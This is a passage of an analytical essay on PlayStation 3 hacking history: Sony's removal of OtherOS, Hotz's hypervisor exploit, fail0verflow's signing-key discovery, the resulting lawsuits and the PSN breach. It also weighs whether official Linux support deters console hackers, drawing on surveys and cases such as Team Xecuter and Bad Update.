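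The exploit depended on how Linux and the hypervisor shared memory. Linux had to request each block of memory from the hypervisor, which then recorded in a table which addresses used by Linux led to that block. This record is called a mapping. When Linux released the block, the hypervisor erased the mapping and could use the memory for something else.

OtherOS let Hotz run his own code in the kernel, the core part of Linux that makes these requests. His code asked for a block of memory, created many mappings to it, and gave it back. While the hypervisor was erasing the mappings, Hotz pressed a button on a circuit board he had wired to the console. According to Hackaday's *ps3 exploit released* (2010), this disturbed the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory, for 40 billionths of a second.

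If the timing was lucky, one of the erasures never reached the memory. The hypervisor then treated the block as free, although Linux still had a working mapping to it, known as a stale mapping. Hotz's code then got the hypervisor to put a new table of mappings in that block. Linux could now edit the table to give itself access to any part of memory, including the part that held the hypervisor.

A game could not have done this, because games do not run in the kernel and Sony had to sign them. The Slim was immune for the same reason. On the older models, though, OtherOS let every owner run their own code in the kernel, which gave attackers a starting point. That risk has to be weighed against the benefit Steil describes, that hobbyists who had OtherOS did not attack the console.

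Hotz gained a way to read the hypervisor's code, which other attackers could then study, and to change it while the console was running. That is enough to count as a break. It came three years and two months after the console's launch, when anybody with an older model could still install Linux.

But the exploit did not let anyone play copied games. The PlayStation 3 decrypted games and checked their signatures in one of the Cell's small cores, which was isolated from the rest of the machine. Even the hypervisor could not read that core's private memory, so controlling the hypervisor did not give Hotz the secret keys. A reader made this point under Hackaday's report of the release. The exploit was also hard to use, because it required opening the console and attaching extra hardware, and it didn't always work the first time. Engadget's *PlayStation 3 exploit released, hackers rejoice* (2010)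 reported that Hotz had tested it on only one version of the firmware, though he thought it would work on the others.

### Update 3.21

On 28 March 2010 Sony announced that its next firmware would disable OtherOS on the older models. *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) gave "security concerns" as the reason without saying what they were. Sony released the update on 1 April, so some owners thought the news was a joke.

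Owners could refuse the update, but they could then no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, so they lost online play and chat. They also could not play any new game or Blu-ray film that required the latest firmware, or watch copy-protected videos stored on a home server. Owners who accepted the update lost Linux and access to the files they had saved under it, so they had to copy off anything they wanted to keep beforehand. Sony installed the latest firmware on any console sent in for repair. New Atlas complained that the update offered owners nothing in return. Sony's announcement drew more than 7,400 comments before the company closed the discussion.

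The Air Force could keep its cluster running because it did not need the PlayStation Network. However, it had trouble replacing consoles that failed, because refurbished ones came back from Sony without OtherOS. The choice was hardest for people who used the same machine for Linux and games, as Sony's advertising had encouraged them to do.

As several people pointed out in comments under Sony's announcement, hackers could decline the update and keep a console on which Hotz's exploit worked. But the update could limit how useful the exploit was. If somebody had turned it into a tool for playing copied games, users would have had to stay on old firmware, offline and unable to play most new games.

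### Was it security or money?

Sony later said on its website that it had removed OtherOS to protect the intellectual property in games and films, and to "address security vulnerabilities of the system". The owners who sued called this a pretext. They argued that Sony wanted to save money, and cited security because its user agreements seemed to allow changes made for that reason.

Sony had a reasonable technical case for removing OtherOS. Hotz had shown that someone who controlled the Linux kernel could take over the hypervisor, and the fault was difficult to repair. A reader of Hackaday's *ps3 hacked* (2010) quoted Hotz as saying that the theory behind the attack "isn't really patchable", although Sony could make the attack much harder to carry out. Lawson, an independent security researcher, also thought the attack was quite difficult to defend against, according to Threatpost's *Inside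 the PlayStation 3 Exploit*. Removing Linux was crude, but it closed this route on every updated console.

The plaintiffs replied that OtherOS was almost useless for piracy. A copied game needs Sony's system software and the graphics chip, and Linux had neither. They added that by January 2011 Sony had not identified any case of someone using OtherOS to copy protected content. Anyone with the right key could copy a Blu-ray film on an ordinary PC.

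This is a good answer to the idea that people were playing copied games under Linux, but a weaker one to Sony's actual worry that people would use Linux to attack the rest of the system. The hypervisor, which Hotz had just got past, kept Linux away from the graphics chip. Sony was removing a feature because of what it might lead to, so the absence of piracy so far doesn't show that Sony invented the danger.

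The plaintiffs' best evidence for their own explanation was the forum post about the Slim, in which Sony had blamed cost. They also cited an August 2009 interview in which Akira Takase, a Sony employee, said that the PlayStation 3's security was very firm and that OtherOS was causing no problem at the time. But he said this four months before Hotz announced his attack, so the interview is weak evidence of what Sony believed in March 2010.

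Cost better explains why Sony left OtherOS out of the Slim than why it removed the feature from older consoles with update 3.21. Disabling Linux could not recover any money Sony had lost on consoles it had already sold, such as the Air Force's. The update did spare Sony the work of testing Linux against each new firmware, but Sony could have avoided that work more quietly by announcing that it would no longer support OtherOS and leaving it to break. Instead, it broke a written promise and invited a lawsuit. The plaintiffs also suggested that IBM had pressed Sony to stop undercutting IBM's expensive Cell servers, but they offered only internet speculation as support.

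The timing fits a security decision much better than a cost-saving one. Sony left OtherOS alone on older consoles for seven months after announcing the Slim, then removed it two months after Hotz published his exploit. Cost probably still mattered, because Sony saw little reason to spend engineers' time on a safer version of a feature it had already dropped from new consoles.

### The class action

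Ventura filed the first suit on 27 April 2010, less than four weeks after the update. The court combined it with several others into a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

The first judge, Richard Seeborg, dismissed most of the claims in February 2011 and the rest that December. The plaintiffs had compared Sony to a carmaker that disabled the batteries in hybrids it had already sold. In *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, Seeborg (2011) instead compared it to a carmaker with a private driving park that admitted hybrids only if their owners agreed to have the battery disabled. Owners who stayed out still had a complete car. Similarly, console owners who refused update 3.21 still had a machine that ran both games and Linux, and the plaintiffs had not shown any right to use the PlayStation Network forever. Seeborg wrote that the choice may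 have been difficult, but "it was still a choice." He acknowledged that Sony's decision might have been a questionable way to treat customers.

An appeal court partly disagreed in January 2014. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Sony PS3 “Other OS” Litigation* (2014) upheld the dismissal of the warranty claims because Sony had talked of a ten-year life for the console but had never promised ten years of OtherOS. It also rejected a computer-fraud claim because owners had installed the update themselves. But it revived the main claims about misleading advertising and unfair business practices. The court held that the plaintiffs had a case if, as they said, they had paid extra for a console with both Linux and online play and Sony had then made them give up one or the other.

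Sony continued to deny liability. It argued that OtherOS had not mattered to the vast majority of buyers, and that it had never advertised the feature on the box or its website. The box text that the plaintiffs quoted does not mention other operating systems. Sony's claim about the website is weaker, because the site had a section on installing Linux, and the printed manual referred readers to it.

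The two sides agreed to settle in 2016, after the plaintiffs' lawyers had questioned seven Sony witnesses and reviewed tens of thousands of pages of documents. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether Sony had removed OtherOS for security or to save money.

Under the settlement, Sony would pay $55 to each owner who could prove they had used OtherOS, and $9 to others who said they had bought the console partly for the feature or had lost something through the update. The lawyers could ask for up to $2.25 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had taken over the case, rejected the deal in February 2017. She objected to the lawyers' share and to how hard it would be for owners to collect. That September, Sony offered a revised settlement of $3.75 million, with a single class of owners who could receive up to $65 each. The payments went out in November 2018 and were $10.07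 each.

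## Did the withdrawal of OtherOS provoke the attacks that followed?

Sony dropped Linux support from the new Slim in September 2009 and removed it from older consoles with update 3.21 in April 2010. People who think OtherOS protected the PlayStation 3 usually blame these decisions for the attacks of the next year and a half. They have a good case for the attack that fail0verflow presented in December 2010. Most of the others had earlier origins or different causes, and the last of them were not attacks on the console.

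| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2009 | Hotz spends three weeks studying the PlayStation 3 |
| 18 August 2009 | Sony announces the Slim, without OtherOS |
| January 2010 | Hotz gets past the hypervisor and publishes his exploit |
| 1 April 2010 | Update 3.21 removes OtherOS from older consoles |
| August 2010 | A retailer announces PSJailbreak, a device that runs copied games |
| 29 December 2010 | Fail0verflow shows how to calculate Sony's signing keys |
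| Early January 2011 | Hotz publishes a master key |
| 11 January 2011 | Sony sues Hotz and members of fail0verflow |
| 4 April 2011 | Anonymous attacks Sony's websites |
| 11 April 2011 | Sony and Hotz announce a settlement |
| 19 April 2011 | Sony notices a break-in at the PlayStation Network |

### Hotz's first attack

Hotz announced his project on 26 December 2009, but he had started it months earlier. He told BBC News in *PS3 'hacked' by iPhone cracker* that he had spent three weeks analysing the hardware the previous summer, taken a long break, and then needed two more weeks to get in. A reader in *Cracking the PS3* (2010), a MetaFilter discussion, quoted his blog as giving the same split, "3 in Boston, 2 here".

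This casts doubt on Steil's argument in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that Hotz attacked the console because the Slim lacked OtherOS. A commenter defended this view by saying that Hotz had started after the Slim came out and was looking for holes that it might share with the older models. But Sony announced the Slim on 18 August, so Hotz may have done some or all of his three weeks' work before he could have known about it.

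Hotz mostly talked about the challenge. "Personally, it's a win for me just to do it," he said in The Register's *Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open* (2010). *Machine Politics*, Kushner's New Yorker profile (2012), reports that somebody mailed Hotz a PlayStation 3 in 2009 and dared him to be the first to crack it. He told Kushner that he hacked out of boredom rather than ideology. He owned one PlayStation 3 game and had never really played it.

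Hotz also told BBC News that he had a motive besides curiosity, "opening up the platform". This sounds more like Steil's explanation, but the console he attacked already ran Linux. His exploit instead raised the prospect of a version of Linux that could use the graphics chip, and of playing PlayStation 2 games on models that no longer supported them. If he had a grievance about Linux, it was probably about the limits Sony had placed on OtherOS from the beginning. In March 2010, a reader of the technology site OSnews suggested that OtherOS had distracted hackers for several crucial years but was "far too crippled" to hold them off forever.

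Update 3.21 had a much clearer effect on Hotz. He had promised to stay away from custom firmware (CFW), altered copies of Sony's system software. When Sony announced it would remove OtherOS, he told owners not to update and said he would look for a way to keep Linux. "I never intended to touch CFW," he wrote. He argued that the dispute was now about whether a company could take back features it had advertised.

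About a week after the update, OSnews reported that he had succeeded. Owners could install his firmware without opening the console, and he thought it might even bring Linux to the Slim. So Sony's decision did provoke him into doing something he had meant to leave alone. But it had little practical effect, since he doesn't seem to have released the firmware. He spent that summer cycling through China, and said publicly that he had stopped working on the console.

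Hotz also warned Sony that "you are potentially turning 100000+ legit users into 'hackers'". He said that traffic to his blog had risen twentyfold after the announcement, but he gave no source for the figure of 100,000. It is more than fifty times Sony's later estimate of how many people ever used OtherOS. Whatever the number, most of those users could only have installed what somebody else had made. Steil's argument depends much more on whether Sony had annoyed the few people who could find a new exploit.

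### PSJailbreak

On 19 August 2010, an Australian retailer announced PSJailbreak, a small device that plugged into the console's USB port and imitated a hub with several gadgets attached. Its false descriptions of these gadgets caused the console to overwrite part of its own memory and then run the device's code.

That was enough to take over Sony's operating system. According to fail0verflow's Chaos Communication Congress slides, the hypervisor and the isolated core that held Sony's keys both remained secure, but neither checked whether someone had altered the operating system after it started. PSJailbreak could therefore change the operating system to run games from the hard disk. This opened the PlayStation 3 to piracy, and it didn't require the control of the hypervisor that Hotz had obtained in January.

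Readers of *Playstation 3 Hacking* doubted that anyone could have developed the device in response to update 3.21. One thought that the research, testing and commercial negotiations must have taken more than four months. The gap between the update and the device was 140 days, or slightly over four and a half months.

I don't find this objection decisive. Hotz had needed about five weeks to get past the hypervisor. Once PSJailbreak was available, hobbyists figured out how it worked and ported the exploit to other devices, and HITBSecNews' *PSJailbreak code leaked online* (2010) reported on 2 September that the code was on the internet. So the device was easy to reproduce once somebody knew the flaw, but the time needed to find the flaw was unpredictable and could have been a week or a year.

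The schedule was tight for a company that also had to make the device and find retailers, so its developers may well have started before April. They don't seem to have said when or why they began.

They had a clear commercial motive. One of Steil's readers gave the price as $150, and Sony had sold more than 35 million consoles. If one owner in a thousand bought the device, sales would exceed $5 million. A company could have hoped to earn this money whether or not Sony supported Linux, because the device's main attraction was copied games.

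Hotz may have helped the developers, as Steil suggested, if only by showing that the console was vulnerable. But he published his exploit before update 3.21, so any help he gave them did not depend on that update.

People who wanted Linux also benefited from PSJailbreak. Fail0verflow's slides describe AsbestOS, a program that replaced Sony's operating system in memory so the console could run Linux again. AsbestOS worked on the Slim, which had never supported OtherOS, and could use 3D graphics. This reversed Steil's usual pattern, since hobbyists recovered Linux partly by building on an attack developed to sell to pirates.

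Sony obtained a court order against the sale of the device in Australia and blocked the exploit with a firmware update. Hackers then extracted the keys for a USB plug that put the console into service mode. With a leaked Sony repair program, they could use this mode to reinstall older firmware on which PSJailbreak still worked. Sony and the pirates were therefore already in a contest that would probably have continued without help from people who wanted Linux.

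### Fail0verflow's attack

Fail0verflow gave the most direct testimony that Sony had provoked the group. In BBC News' *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*, a member called pytey said that after Sony removed OtherOS, the console "became a valid target." He said this was the group's motivation, and that its members had spent months looking for a way in.

At the Chaos Communication Congress, the group made the same point with joke versions of the trophies that PlayStation games give players. It awarded Sony "Draw Attention!" for leaving OtherOS out of the Slim and "Pissed Off Hackers" for removing it from the older consoles.

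The group's abstract in the Chaos Communication Congress programme was less precise about the order of events. It placed the first PlayStation 3 hacks of 2010 "soon after" Sony removed OtherOS. This is true of PSJailbreak, but Hotz published his exploit two months before update 3.21, so it is true of his exploit only if the removal refers to the launch of the Slim.

Fail0verflow went much further than PSJailbreak. It found flaws in the programs that checked and decrypted the console's software. It also found that Sony's signing software reused a number that should have been random for each signature, so anyone could calculate the secret signing key from two signatures. Pytey thought that Sony could fix this only by issuing new hardware.

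The group's conduct was mostly consistent with its stated aim. It published its method but held back the keys, and its members had already made homebrew tools for the Wii. Engadget reported that the group wanted Linux on every PlayStation 3. That went beyond restoring what Sony had removed from older consoles, because it included every Slim.

Hackers had a reason to emphasise Linux, because it sounded better than piracy to the public and possibly to a judge. One of Steil's readers claimed to have written a console hack for piracy and added restrictions on copied games only to protect himself. This claim is anonymous and can't be checked, but it shows why a stated interest in Linux is weak evidence by itself. Fail0verflow's stated interest is more credible because the group had built a program that brought Linux back.

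According to The Escapist, the group also claimed that Sony's security was so bad that it was inconceivable the console would have lasted four years if people had been trying to break it. But in January, Hotz had told The Register that the PlayStation 3 was a "pretty secure system" and that Sony had been right to put all of its protection in place from the first day. Apple, by contrast, had strengthened the iPhone's security gradually, so he could use what he learned from each version to attack the next.

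Both may have been partly right, because they had looked at different parts of the system. Sony relied heavily on encrypting its code so that attackers could not study it. Once attackers controlled the operating system, as PSJailbreak allowed, they could make the console decrypt the code. The serious mistakes had been there all along, but attackers had to get through another layer to find them. The four-year wait therefore doesn't show that nobody had tried.

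Fail0verflow's members may also have been busy with the Wii, which they had worked on together since 2008. They wrote in their slides that it "had a good run", with a million users of their Homebrew Channel, a program for starting homebrew. People may have turned to the PlayStation 3 only when they had largely finished with the Wii, a pattern similar to the one in Steil's account of the GameCube. Pytey's statement counts against this explanation, but the anger and the free time could both have contributed.

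### The master key and Sony's lawsuit

Hotz returned to the PlayStation 3 a few days after fail0verflow's talk. He used a similar technique to obtain a master key, which he published on his website with a demonstration. He told BBC News that the group's work had prompted him: "What fun is a race if no-one else is running". According to Kushner, Hotz also wanted total control of the console and a way to restore what Sony had removed.

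Hotz also seemed interested in a job with a console maker. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) quoted a note in which he invited all three console makers to contact him if they wanted their next machine to be secure. The removal of OtherOS gave him a cause, but competition and the prospect of such a job evidently appealed to him too.

Hotz said he hated that the key would enable piracy, and he designed his own software not to run copied games. But anyone could use the key without his software. Fail0verflow criticised the key's release, saying that it would make piracy easier "without accomplishing anything intrinsically useful". People who wanted Linux could therefore differ in how much damage they were prepared to cause.

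On 11 January 2011 Sony sued Hotz, two named members of fail0verflow and up to 100 unidentified people. It accused them of bypassing copy protection, computer fraud and helping others infringe copyright, among other things. Fail0verflow replied that it had never published keys or code that could break into the PlayStation 3, according to *Sony Sues PS3 Hackers* (2011), another MetaFilter discussion. Defending himself on television, Hotz said the case was about "whether you really own that device that you purchased" (Martin, 2011, *PS3 hacker defends console jailbreak*).

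Later that month the court ordered Hotz to stop distributing his work and to hand over the computers he had used for it. It also let Sony seek information from companies including Google, Twitter and his website's host to identify people who had downloaded the files. Sony also obtained records from his PayPal account. This widened the dispute to people who had only visited a website or donated money.

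Sony and Hotz settled before a trial. Hotz denied wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on reverse-engineering Sony's products. In *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), Sony said it appreciated his willingness to resolve the case quickly. Under the announcement, one reader still wished for OtherOS back, and another wrote that he hadn't cried when Sony removed it.

A month later, Sony's engineers invited Hotz to their American headquarters. Kushner describes him arriving ready for a fight with lawyers and finding respectful engineers who wanted to know how he had beaten their system. Steil had advised console makers in 2005 to talk to hackers before the hackers published their work, but Sony held this meeting about sixteen months after Hotz's first exploit.

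### Anonymous and the PlayStation Network

Anonymous was a loose online collective that anyone could join by claiming to belong. In early April 2011 it turned on Sony, citing the lawsuits. In a statement quoted in Computerworld's *Hacker group 'Anonymous' sets sights on Sony* (2011), it complained of "your recent legal action against our fellow hackers, GeoHot and Graf_Chokolo". GeoHot was Hotz's online name, and Graf_Chokolo was Alexander Egorenkov, another PlayStation 3 hacker whom Sony had sued.

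Rashid (2011), in *Anonymous Gets Personal with Sony Attack*, reported that Anonymous supporters flooded several Sony websites with traffic on 4 April to make them unavailable. They also attacked the website of the firm handling Sony's case. This kind of attack needs no access to a PlayStation and doesn't help its owner run Linux or copied games.

A video did demand that Sony allow people to modify the PlayStation 3 as well as drop the case against Hotz, so the older dispute was not over. But Anonymous had shown no comparable reaction to update 3.21 a year earlier. Its anger at the lawsuit also continued after the settlement. Gameranx's *Anonymous Plans Future Attacks on Sony* (2011) reported that the group was planning protests at Sony's shops over the company's demands for information about people who had watched Hotz's videos or given him money.

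Anonymous did not force Sony to settle either. The joint statement reproduced in iClarified's *Sony and Geohot Settle Court Battle, Hotz Consents to Permanent Injuction* (2011) says the parties agreed in principle on 31 March, several days before the attacks.

On 19 April, technicians in San Diego noticed four servers restarting without authorisation. Sony found that someone had broken in, and it shut down the PlayStation Network. The intruders had exposed personal information from 77 million accounts, including passwords and dates of birth. Sony also found a breach at Sony Online Entertainment, a separate games service, affecting another 24 million accounts. On 1 May, Sony announced in *Some PlayStation Network and Qriocity Services to be Available This Week* (2011) that services would return gradually, starting with online games, music and video.

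It is unclear who carried out the attack. Investigators found a file on one of the servers named "Anonymous" that contained one of the group's slogans, "We Are Legion". The file may be a genuine signature or an attempt to blame Anonymous. Anonymous denied responsibility, and a statement shared in *Anonymous issues a Press Release* blamed Sony's negligence. The denial is hard to assess because a group without members or leaders can't know what everyone using its name has done.

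Hotz condemned the theft. In a post reproduced in iClarified's *Geohot Says He Is Not Involved In Sony PSN Attack* (2011), he denied involvement and sympathised with the people whose data the intruders had taken. He distinguished exploring a device you own from breaking into somebody else's server.

Kushner thought the earlier protests and the breach were clearly linked, though he acknowledged the intruder might have just taken advantage of the chaos. He seems too confident of the link to me. A database of 77 million customers would have attracted thieves in any year. Even if somebody attacked the network to punish Sony, the lawsuit is a much more likely grievance than an update from the previous spring.

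In June LulzSec, a splinter group of Anonymous, broke into the Sony Pictures website. LulzSec said it wanted to expose Sony's poor security, and mocked the company for storing passwords unencrypted. The following March, American prosecutors announced charges against six members of Anonymous and LulzSec. Kushner, writing after that, still could not say who carried out the April breach.

This shows little about whether OtherOS protected the console. At most, it shows that the removal helped provoke fail0verflow, whose work helped Hotz obtain the key, and that Sony then sued Hotz when it could have chosen not to.

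### What would have happened anyway?

The effect of update 3.21 is hard to isolate because Sony removed OtherOS in response to Hotz's exploit, so the later attacks followed both. The exploit alone could have encouraged other attackers by showing that the PlayStation 3 was vulnerable and giving them something to study.

Invented rates, like those in the earlier worked example, can show how strong the evidence from timing is. If piracy breaks arrived at a rate of 0.25 per year, the chance of one within the 140 days between update 3.21 and PSJailbreak would be 9 percent. If something had tripled the rate to 0.75, the chance would be 25 percent. A person who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 73 percent confident in the higher one, but couldn't determine from this calculation whether the removal or Hotz's exploit raised it.

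Predictions made before PSJailbreak are a little more useful than explanations made afterwards. On OSnews in April 2010, one reader suspected that pirated games would appear relatively soon after the removal of OtherOS, because the feature had kept most enthusiasts happy. Another replied that security decisions should not rest on appeasement, and that the console's protection was strong enough to keep any piracy limited. Pirated games did appear within five months, but the first reader's reason was less accurate, because a company selling a piracy device made them possible before the angry enthusiasts did.

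Sony also might not have avoided trouble by keeping OtherOS. TMCnet (2011) called the removal a red rag to the homebrew community, but asked whether Sony had much choice. Keeping OtherOS would have given some hobbyists less reason to attack, but would also have left Hotz's route past the hypervisor open unless Sony found another defence.

Hotz's January exploit came before update 3.21, so the update could not have provoked it. The exploit would probably have happened without the Slim too, since he had started that summer and mostly wanted the challenge. This is enough to reject Steil's claim that a PlayStation 3 with OtherOS would never have been hacked, if getting past the hypervisor counts as a hack.

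PSJailbreak, or something like it, probably would also have appeared, though perhaps later. We are less sure of this because we don't know when its developers started. If they began in April 2010 because they expected hobbyists to want Linux back, the case for provocation would be much stronger. But they sold a device for playing copied games, and customers had wanted one since 2006.

The removal probably made the most difference to fail0verflow's attack. The group named it as the motive, worked for months and built software to restore Linux. If Sony had kept OtherOS, the group's members might have continued using it or moved to another device. Somebody else could still have found the signing mistake, particularly since Sony had blocked PSJailbreak and pirates needed a replacement. But that might have taken much longer, and whoever found the mistake would have had less reason to explain it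 publicly.

Provoking fail0verflow could therefore have done Sony serious harm even if pirates would have broken the console's security anyway. Sony had blocked PSJailbreak with an update, but it had no comparably simple way to revoke an exposed signing key.

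## Who breaks consoles, and what do they want?

Of the people who broke the PlayStation 3, fail0verflow was the most likely to have been content if Sony had kept OtherOS. Steil's argument therefore depends on whether the people who do the decisive work are usually like fail0verflow or more like Hotz and the makers of PSJailbreak.

Console hackers have at least six motives, and many people have several at once.

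| Motive | Person or group | Would official Linux satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux and homebrew | The Xbox Linux Project, fail0verflow | Often, if the permitted version is good enough |
| Free games | People who altered Xbox 360 disc drives | No |
| Money | Team Xecuter, a group accused of selling hacking devices | No, as long as customers want copied games |
| The challenge | The author of Bad Update, an Xbox 360 exploit | No |
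| Preservation | Dan Elkins, who petitions to keep abandoned games playable | No, because the aim is to run the original games |
| Security research | The researcher who broke the Xbox One in 2026 | Probably not |

### The argument over Steil's table

Steil claimed in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that playing copied games was not the motive for any of the hacks in his table. Several readers replied that people had hacked the Xbox 360's disc drive first, and had done so only to play copied games. One reader said that homebrew became practical on the Xbox 360 only in late 2009 or early 2010, and then only on some consoles.

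Domke agreed that the drive hack came in 2006 and that its purpose was piracy. He said Steil had ignored it because it was separate from the hypervisor attack that first allowed homebrew, and suggested giving the drive its own row. Another reader objected that the homebrew attack had also relied on an altered drive. Domke answered that the altered drive was only a convenience, because a person could also start the console with an original *King Kong* disc and then swap in the modified copy by hand.

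So Domke gave up the claim that piracy never came first and defended the narrower claim that hacks with a commercial or piracy background rarely contributed anything new or clever. He could name only PSJailbreak and perhaps one disc-drive exploit as exceptions. He may well be right, but whether a hack was clever makes no difference to a publisher losing sales.

A reader called John said that many "Linux hacks" came from members of groups that distributed pirated games. He claimed that an early Xbox hack had circulated privately as a way to start copied games before its makers released it as a Linux loader. He also thought a hack could cost thousands of dollars to develop, which only a business selling to pirates would spend. Asked for an example, he named Huang's work on the Xbox. Domke replied that Huang's equipment had cost less than about $200, and that Huang had destroyed one console,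 out of curiosity. John's claims about piracy groups are harder to refute because nobody in the discussion could check them.

Sony supported Linux on the PlayStation 2 and the PlayStation 3, the only two consoles for which the 2010 version of Steil's table lists piracy as a motive. This supports Steil, because it is what one would expect if official Linux keeps hobbyists away. But it also means that pirates broke both consoles without waiting for hobbyists to do it, which undermines his argument.

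Domke's best evidence was his prediction that the people trying to bring OtherOS back would "dismantle all security in this process", including the isolated core that held Sony's keys, although pirates already had what they needed. Fail0verflow's talk that December largely proved him right.

### What Xbox owners said they wanted

The only large survey of console modders concerns the first Xbox. In *Outlaw Community Innovations*, Schulz and Wagner (2008) analysed 2,256 responses collected in March and April 2005 from readers of a general Xbox modification website and the Xbox Linux Project's website. About 20 percent of respondents had contributed to unauthorised software for the console. The researchers called them innovators and the rest adopters.

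| | Innovators | Adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Fun of hacking was important or very important | 78.1% | 63.4% |
| Playing pirated games was important or very important | 57.8% | 66.1% |

The innovators cared more about fun and less about piracy than the adopters did, as Steil would expect, but the difference on piracy is small. More than half of the people writing software for the Xbox also considered free games an important reason to modify it. They respected copyright in general no more than the adopters did. On average, respondents owned about 53 games, of which 13 were originals.

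Only 36 percent had installed Linux, although the survey recruited partly through a Linux website. Nearly 95 percent had installed a homebrew media player, which played music and films from the console's hard disk. Microsoft might have satisfied more of these people by supplying a decent media player than by signing Linux.

The survey suggests that Steil's division of hackers into people who want Linux, people who want homebrew and people who want copies is too simple. Someone who wants both Linux and free games still has a reason to attack after the maker has permitted Linux. But the survey isn't direct evidence of what the best attackers wanted. Only 22 percent of the 447 innovators, or about 98 people, had worked on security hacks and tools, and most of those had probably never found a new flaw.

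### Fail0verflow's four consoles

Fail0verflow's members knew both the attackers and the users. In 2015 they demonstrated Linux on a PlayStation 4 and published notes on what followed their earlier work. The group had tried a different approach on each console, largely because the previous approach had helped pirates.

On the Wii, the group did nearly everything itself, from the exploits to the tools other hobbyists needed to write software. A large and productive homebrew community grew around this work, which pirates also used. On the PlayStation 3, the group released its exploits and left others to organise the community. It concluded that effectively only people interested in piracy used the exploits. Its program for restoring Linux interested few people who hadn't already been running OtherOS. The group blamed the missing graphics driver and the processor, which it found underpowered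 and annoying to program.

Sony's removal of OtherOS provoked fail0verflow, but when the group made Linux available to everyone again, few people wanted it. This weakens the claim that the removal provoked a large Linux community.

Before releasing any exploits for the Wii U, Nintendo's next console, fail0verflow asked for help with Linux. Several people were interested, but nobody with the right experience came forward. Other hackers then published their own exploits, and piracy quickly became one of the main uses, so fail0verflow had at most delayed piracy by holding back.

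Two years before the PlayStation 4 demonstration, a member of fail0verflow had called the console uninteresting because it was a glorified PC. The group changed its mind partly because the hardware was stranger than expected, and partly because "hacking consoles is fun after all". It found the security fairly simple. The operating system and web browser were both based on open-source software, and the group thought flaws in them were relatively easy to find. Getting Linux to run on the unusual hardware was harder.

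So fail0verflow decided to publish its Linux work without an exploit. Anyone who wanted to use it would have to find their own exploit or wait for somebody else to publish one. The group hoped this would lead people to work on improving Linux, which was useless for piracy, instead of studying Sony's system software, which pirates needed to understand.

This is close to Steil's argument, except that hackers rather than the console's maker were offering the distraction. fail0verflow's plan also had a better chance of attracting people than OtherOS did, because the group expected 3D graphics to work within months and thousands of commercial games already ran on Linux. But the group had no results yet. It was also certain that other people would release exploits, and other teams had already got into the core of Sony's operating system. If the group was right, pirates did not depend on its work,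 and diverting the hobbyists would probably have gained Sony little time.

The four cases support Steil's account of who did the early work on the Wii. They give much less support to the idea that pirates could not have succeeded without that work, because after the Wii somebody else was usually willing to supply an exploit.

### How many people want homebrew?

Fail0verflow's 2010 slides for the Chaos Communication Congress gave figures of 73 million Wiis and one million users of its Homebrew Channel, or about 1.4 percent. The Open Rights Group's 2011 comment piece, *A hacker's playground*, called a similar figure "pretty good going". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2012) cited Huang's estimate of more than two million users and reported sales of 95 million Wiis. On those numbers, the share had risen to about 2 percent.

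One million people is five hundred times Sony's estimate for OtherOS. Some of the difference is because homebrew on the Wii could use the console's graphics and controllers. Piracy probably explains some of it too, but Huang's figure doesn't measure how many users ever played a copied game.

The million is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many Wii owners had hacked their consoles purely for homebrew. It also leaves out people who would have liked homebrew but didn't want to risk damaging their console. Still, demand for homebrew was clearly much larger than demand for Linux, and a maker that permits only Linux may leave most homebrew demand unmet.

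A console maker may be able to meet some of this demand without Linux, as Microsoft seems to have done with the Xbox 360. Microsoft ran a programme that let independent developers publish games fairly easily, and more than 2,000 such games were available by 2012. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said this was why the Xbox 360 had no strong homebrew community. Another reason may be that few of the consoles could run homebrew. The programme had no effect on people who altered the disc drive to play copied games.

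### Team Xecuter

Piracy can also pay for skilled work. Schäfer's *How Hardware Hacking Constitutes Grey Markets* describes how a modchip trade funded by piracy grew up around the original Xbox, alongside hackers with very different motives. American prosecutors later described a much more organised business, Team Xecuter, with more than a dozen members around the world. In October 2020 they announced charges against three of its alleged leaders. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody*, some members found flaws in consoles and designed devices to exploit them, while others built websites, manufactured the devices or sold them.

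The indictment covered sales from June 2013 to August 2020, under names such as Gateway 3DS and SX Pro. Prosecutors alleged that the group sometimes claimed to help people who wanted to make their own games, although customers overwhelmingly wanted to play pirated ones. Some of its devices came with copied games already on them. Customers had to buy a "license" to play pirated games with SX OS, the group's altered system software for Nintendo's Switch. One of the three, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty the following year.

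The licence is good evidence of what people would pay for. Charging for the ability to play copied games would have made little sense if most customers had wanted homebrew.

Domke's point that companies rarely pay for the first attack on a new device is reasonable for a single console. But a business that sells devices for several consoles over seven years can afford some failures, much as a drug company can. It can also use hobbyists' discoveries. In its announcement, the Justice Department doesn't distinguish these from flaws that Team Xecuter found itself. Official Linux might slow such a group by reducing free research, but it wouldn't remove the group's income.

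### Bad Update

Other hackers attack consoles that hardly anyone still needs them to break. In 2025 a professional security engineer published Bad Update, an exploit for the Xbox 360's hypervisor, almost twenty years after the console went on sale. According to icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, the engineer had searched the hypervisor for flaws nearly 15 years earlier, found nothing significant, and then spent seven years working in security. The engineer now wanted to beat it as "the final boss" of a long hobby.

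Finding and developing the exploit took about two and a half months. The author began by looking for simple mistakes, found none, and admits that an easy success would have been disappointing.

Bad Update isn't very useful to an ordinary owner. It works about a third of the time, can take 20 minutes or more, and has to be run again whenever the console restarts. The author advised people who wanted a modified Xbox 360 to use an older hardware method instead. The author reported the flaw to Microsoft and then retired from console hacking, having "learned all I wanted to learn".

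Microsoft probably could not have prevented this by permitting homebrew. The author used a homebrew program to show that the exploit worked, but already had a modified console that could run such programs. Strong security may even attract people like this. The Open Rights Group piece made a similar point about Sony in 2011, arguing that each new patch gives hobbyists another puzzle.

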